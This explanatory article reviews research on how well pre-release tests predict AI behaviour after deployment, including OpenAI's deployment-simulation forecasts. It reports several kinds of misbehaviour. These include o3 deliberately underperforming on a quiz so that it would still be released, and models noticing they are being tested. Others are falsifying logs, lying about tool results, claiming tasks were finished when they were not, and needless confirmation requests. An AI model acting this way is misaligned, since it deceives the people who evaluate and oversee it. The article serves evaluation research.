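Users can reach a bad answer even when a model gives them a good one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined facing the problem at home. They chose one of five courses of action, ranging from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named the illnesses that had influenced their choice.

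The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source it liked. They collected 600 responses for each of the four groups. The right answers were known because three physicians had decided the correct course of action for each scenario and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
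|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A developer who tested only the models would have expected most users to learn what might be wrong with them.

When a model works alone, it gets the whole scenario, but a participant chooses which symptoms to type in and then decides which parts of the reply to believe. Information can get lost at both steps. A better model might recover some of it by asking about symptoms the user left out, and current models are much stronger than the three in this study. People who are really ill may also describe their symptoms more carefully than people imagining them. The gap could therefore be quite different today, but a test that gives the model all the facts can't measure it.

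### Models that recognize a test

Language models can behave better than usual when they detect signs of a test, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera, so test results can give a misleading impression of how they will behave after release. This is a particular problem for tests of honesty and safety.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced how such awareness grew in OpenAI's model o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. In tests of whether the model would deceive or cheat, the share of responses in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also measured "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring outside the story of the task. Metagaming became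 more common in tests of ability too, and longer reasoning didn't explain the increase.

Awareness of a test can make a model's results look better or worse. In one test, the model learns that a high score on a quiz would prevent its release. The finished o3 underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of its attempts, compared with 1.7% before the later stages of training. An evaluator who relied on those quiz scores would underestimate what the model can do.

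In another test, the instructions push the model to falsify a log. Between the same two points in training, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to think about the grader less, or it may still have those thoughts but have learned not to write them down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations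 it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These percentages show that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not how often it thinks about this unprompted. The model recognized every transcript from the coding benchmark SWE-bench as a test, but it never mentioned being tested for alignment in its reasoning during the benchmark. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of samples from tests designed to tempt the model into scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Awareness of being tested therefore casts more doubt on the results of the scheming tests than on a coding score.

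### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Real conversations don't look like tests, and they come in the proportions that users actually send. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to use them before a release, which it calls deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
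2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for a model grader for each kind, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

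Williams and colleagues applied this to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and several other kinds of traffic, so their results apply to only part of what users do.

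The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech. The other nine included lying about the results of a tool, claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done, and asking for needless confirmation.

The simulated conversations also seemed to avoid most of the problem with test awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the change in style might help it recognize the test.

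### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had another way to predict whether a new model would behave better or worse: a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations, that made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%).

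Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were in one category, extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change every time. The simulation had a much smaller advantage on the other ten large changes, where it was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

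The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
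|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. But the forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search.

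A simple baseline is to predict that each behavior will occur at the same rate as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviors. The median error was about 1.5 for both methods, judging by the published rates.

For the main statistical test, Williams and colleagues used the same kind of loss that developers use in pretraining. If *p* is the forecast rate and *f* is the real one, the loss per reply is

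−*f* ln *p* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)

The simulation's average loss over the 20 behaviors was no lower than that of the previous rates (*p* = 0.66). Common behaviors have the most weight in this average. The simulation did better than the previous rates on lying about tools, but its worse predictions on invented facts cancelled that gain, and calculator hacking made its average loss slightly higher.

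The researchers point out that the simulation did better when a behavior's rate changed a lot. Its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors the simulation, because the 11 behaviors were selected for changes that made the previous rate a poor forecast. Nobody knows before release which behaviors will change that much. Still, developers care most about large changes, and using the previous rate as the forecast can never predict one.

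Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the results. The analyses of the earlier models were retrospective. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts didn't beat the previous rates either.

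There was only one case on which to test the automated audit. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only important new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during this period. The audit would have found it before release, but the behavior was fairly common, so this is weak evidence about whether the audit would find a rare one.

### Where the errors came from

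A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people start having different conversations. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. Because these conversations come from the same period as the real rate, any remaining difference must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

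Suppose a behavior occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in deployment. In the simulator, GPT-5.4 shows it 10 times per 100,000 when continuing its own conversations and 12 times when continuing GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment lowers the rate by a factor of 3, and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. If they are right, their next set of forecasts should be noticeably better, but they have not yet published one that tests this.

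The shift in conversations may be harder to remove. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might help, though some of the variation came from OpenAI's changes to the product's instructions. These releases also didn't give users radically new tools. If a new model can run a person's calendar for the first time, old conversations will contain few of the requests people will make.

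Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. The team therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the grader's error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool responses, so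 a different grader might notice flaws that this one missed.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

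WildChat conversations predicted misbehavior after release better than one might expect, given that they were two to three years old. According to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), they even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the real rate. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to tool use, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

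Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to detect. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. The effect was strongest when the grader had to judge whether a model was concealing its uncertainty.

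Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial tests of risky behavior, the two rankings were almost identical. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may favor models from its own company. They also don't know whether WildChat picks up serious risks or whether Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts.

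### Shared graders and rare failures

After release, OpenAI checks each forecast with the same model grader that produced it. This is a sensible way to test whether the simulation matches reality, because changing the grader would confuse the comparison. But a forecast can then seem perfect when both it and the measured rate are wrong. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader detects half of these lies. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 100 per 100,000, so the forecast error would be zero although the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but only trusted labels on a random sample of the new model's replies would show whether the graders still work for that model.

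The method also replays only one reply at a time, so unlike the Oxford study, it can't show how a user reacts to that reply or how the conversation develops over the next hour. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were of how often single replies contain misbehavior, not of what happens to the user.

Detecting rare failures takes far more data than the team used. OpenAI estimates that the simulation can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations.

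Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling, as inverse-probability weighting does. That would help only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky. For dangers that old conversations don't bring out, OpenAI continues to use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Red-teaming can find a failure that no random sample would contain, but it can't measure how often users will run into it.
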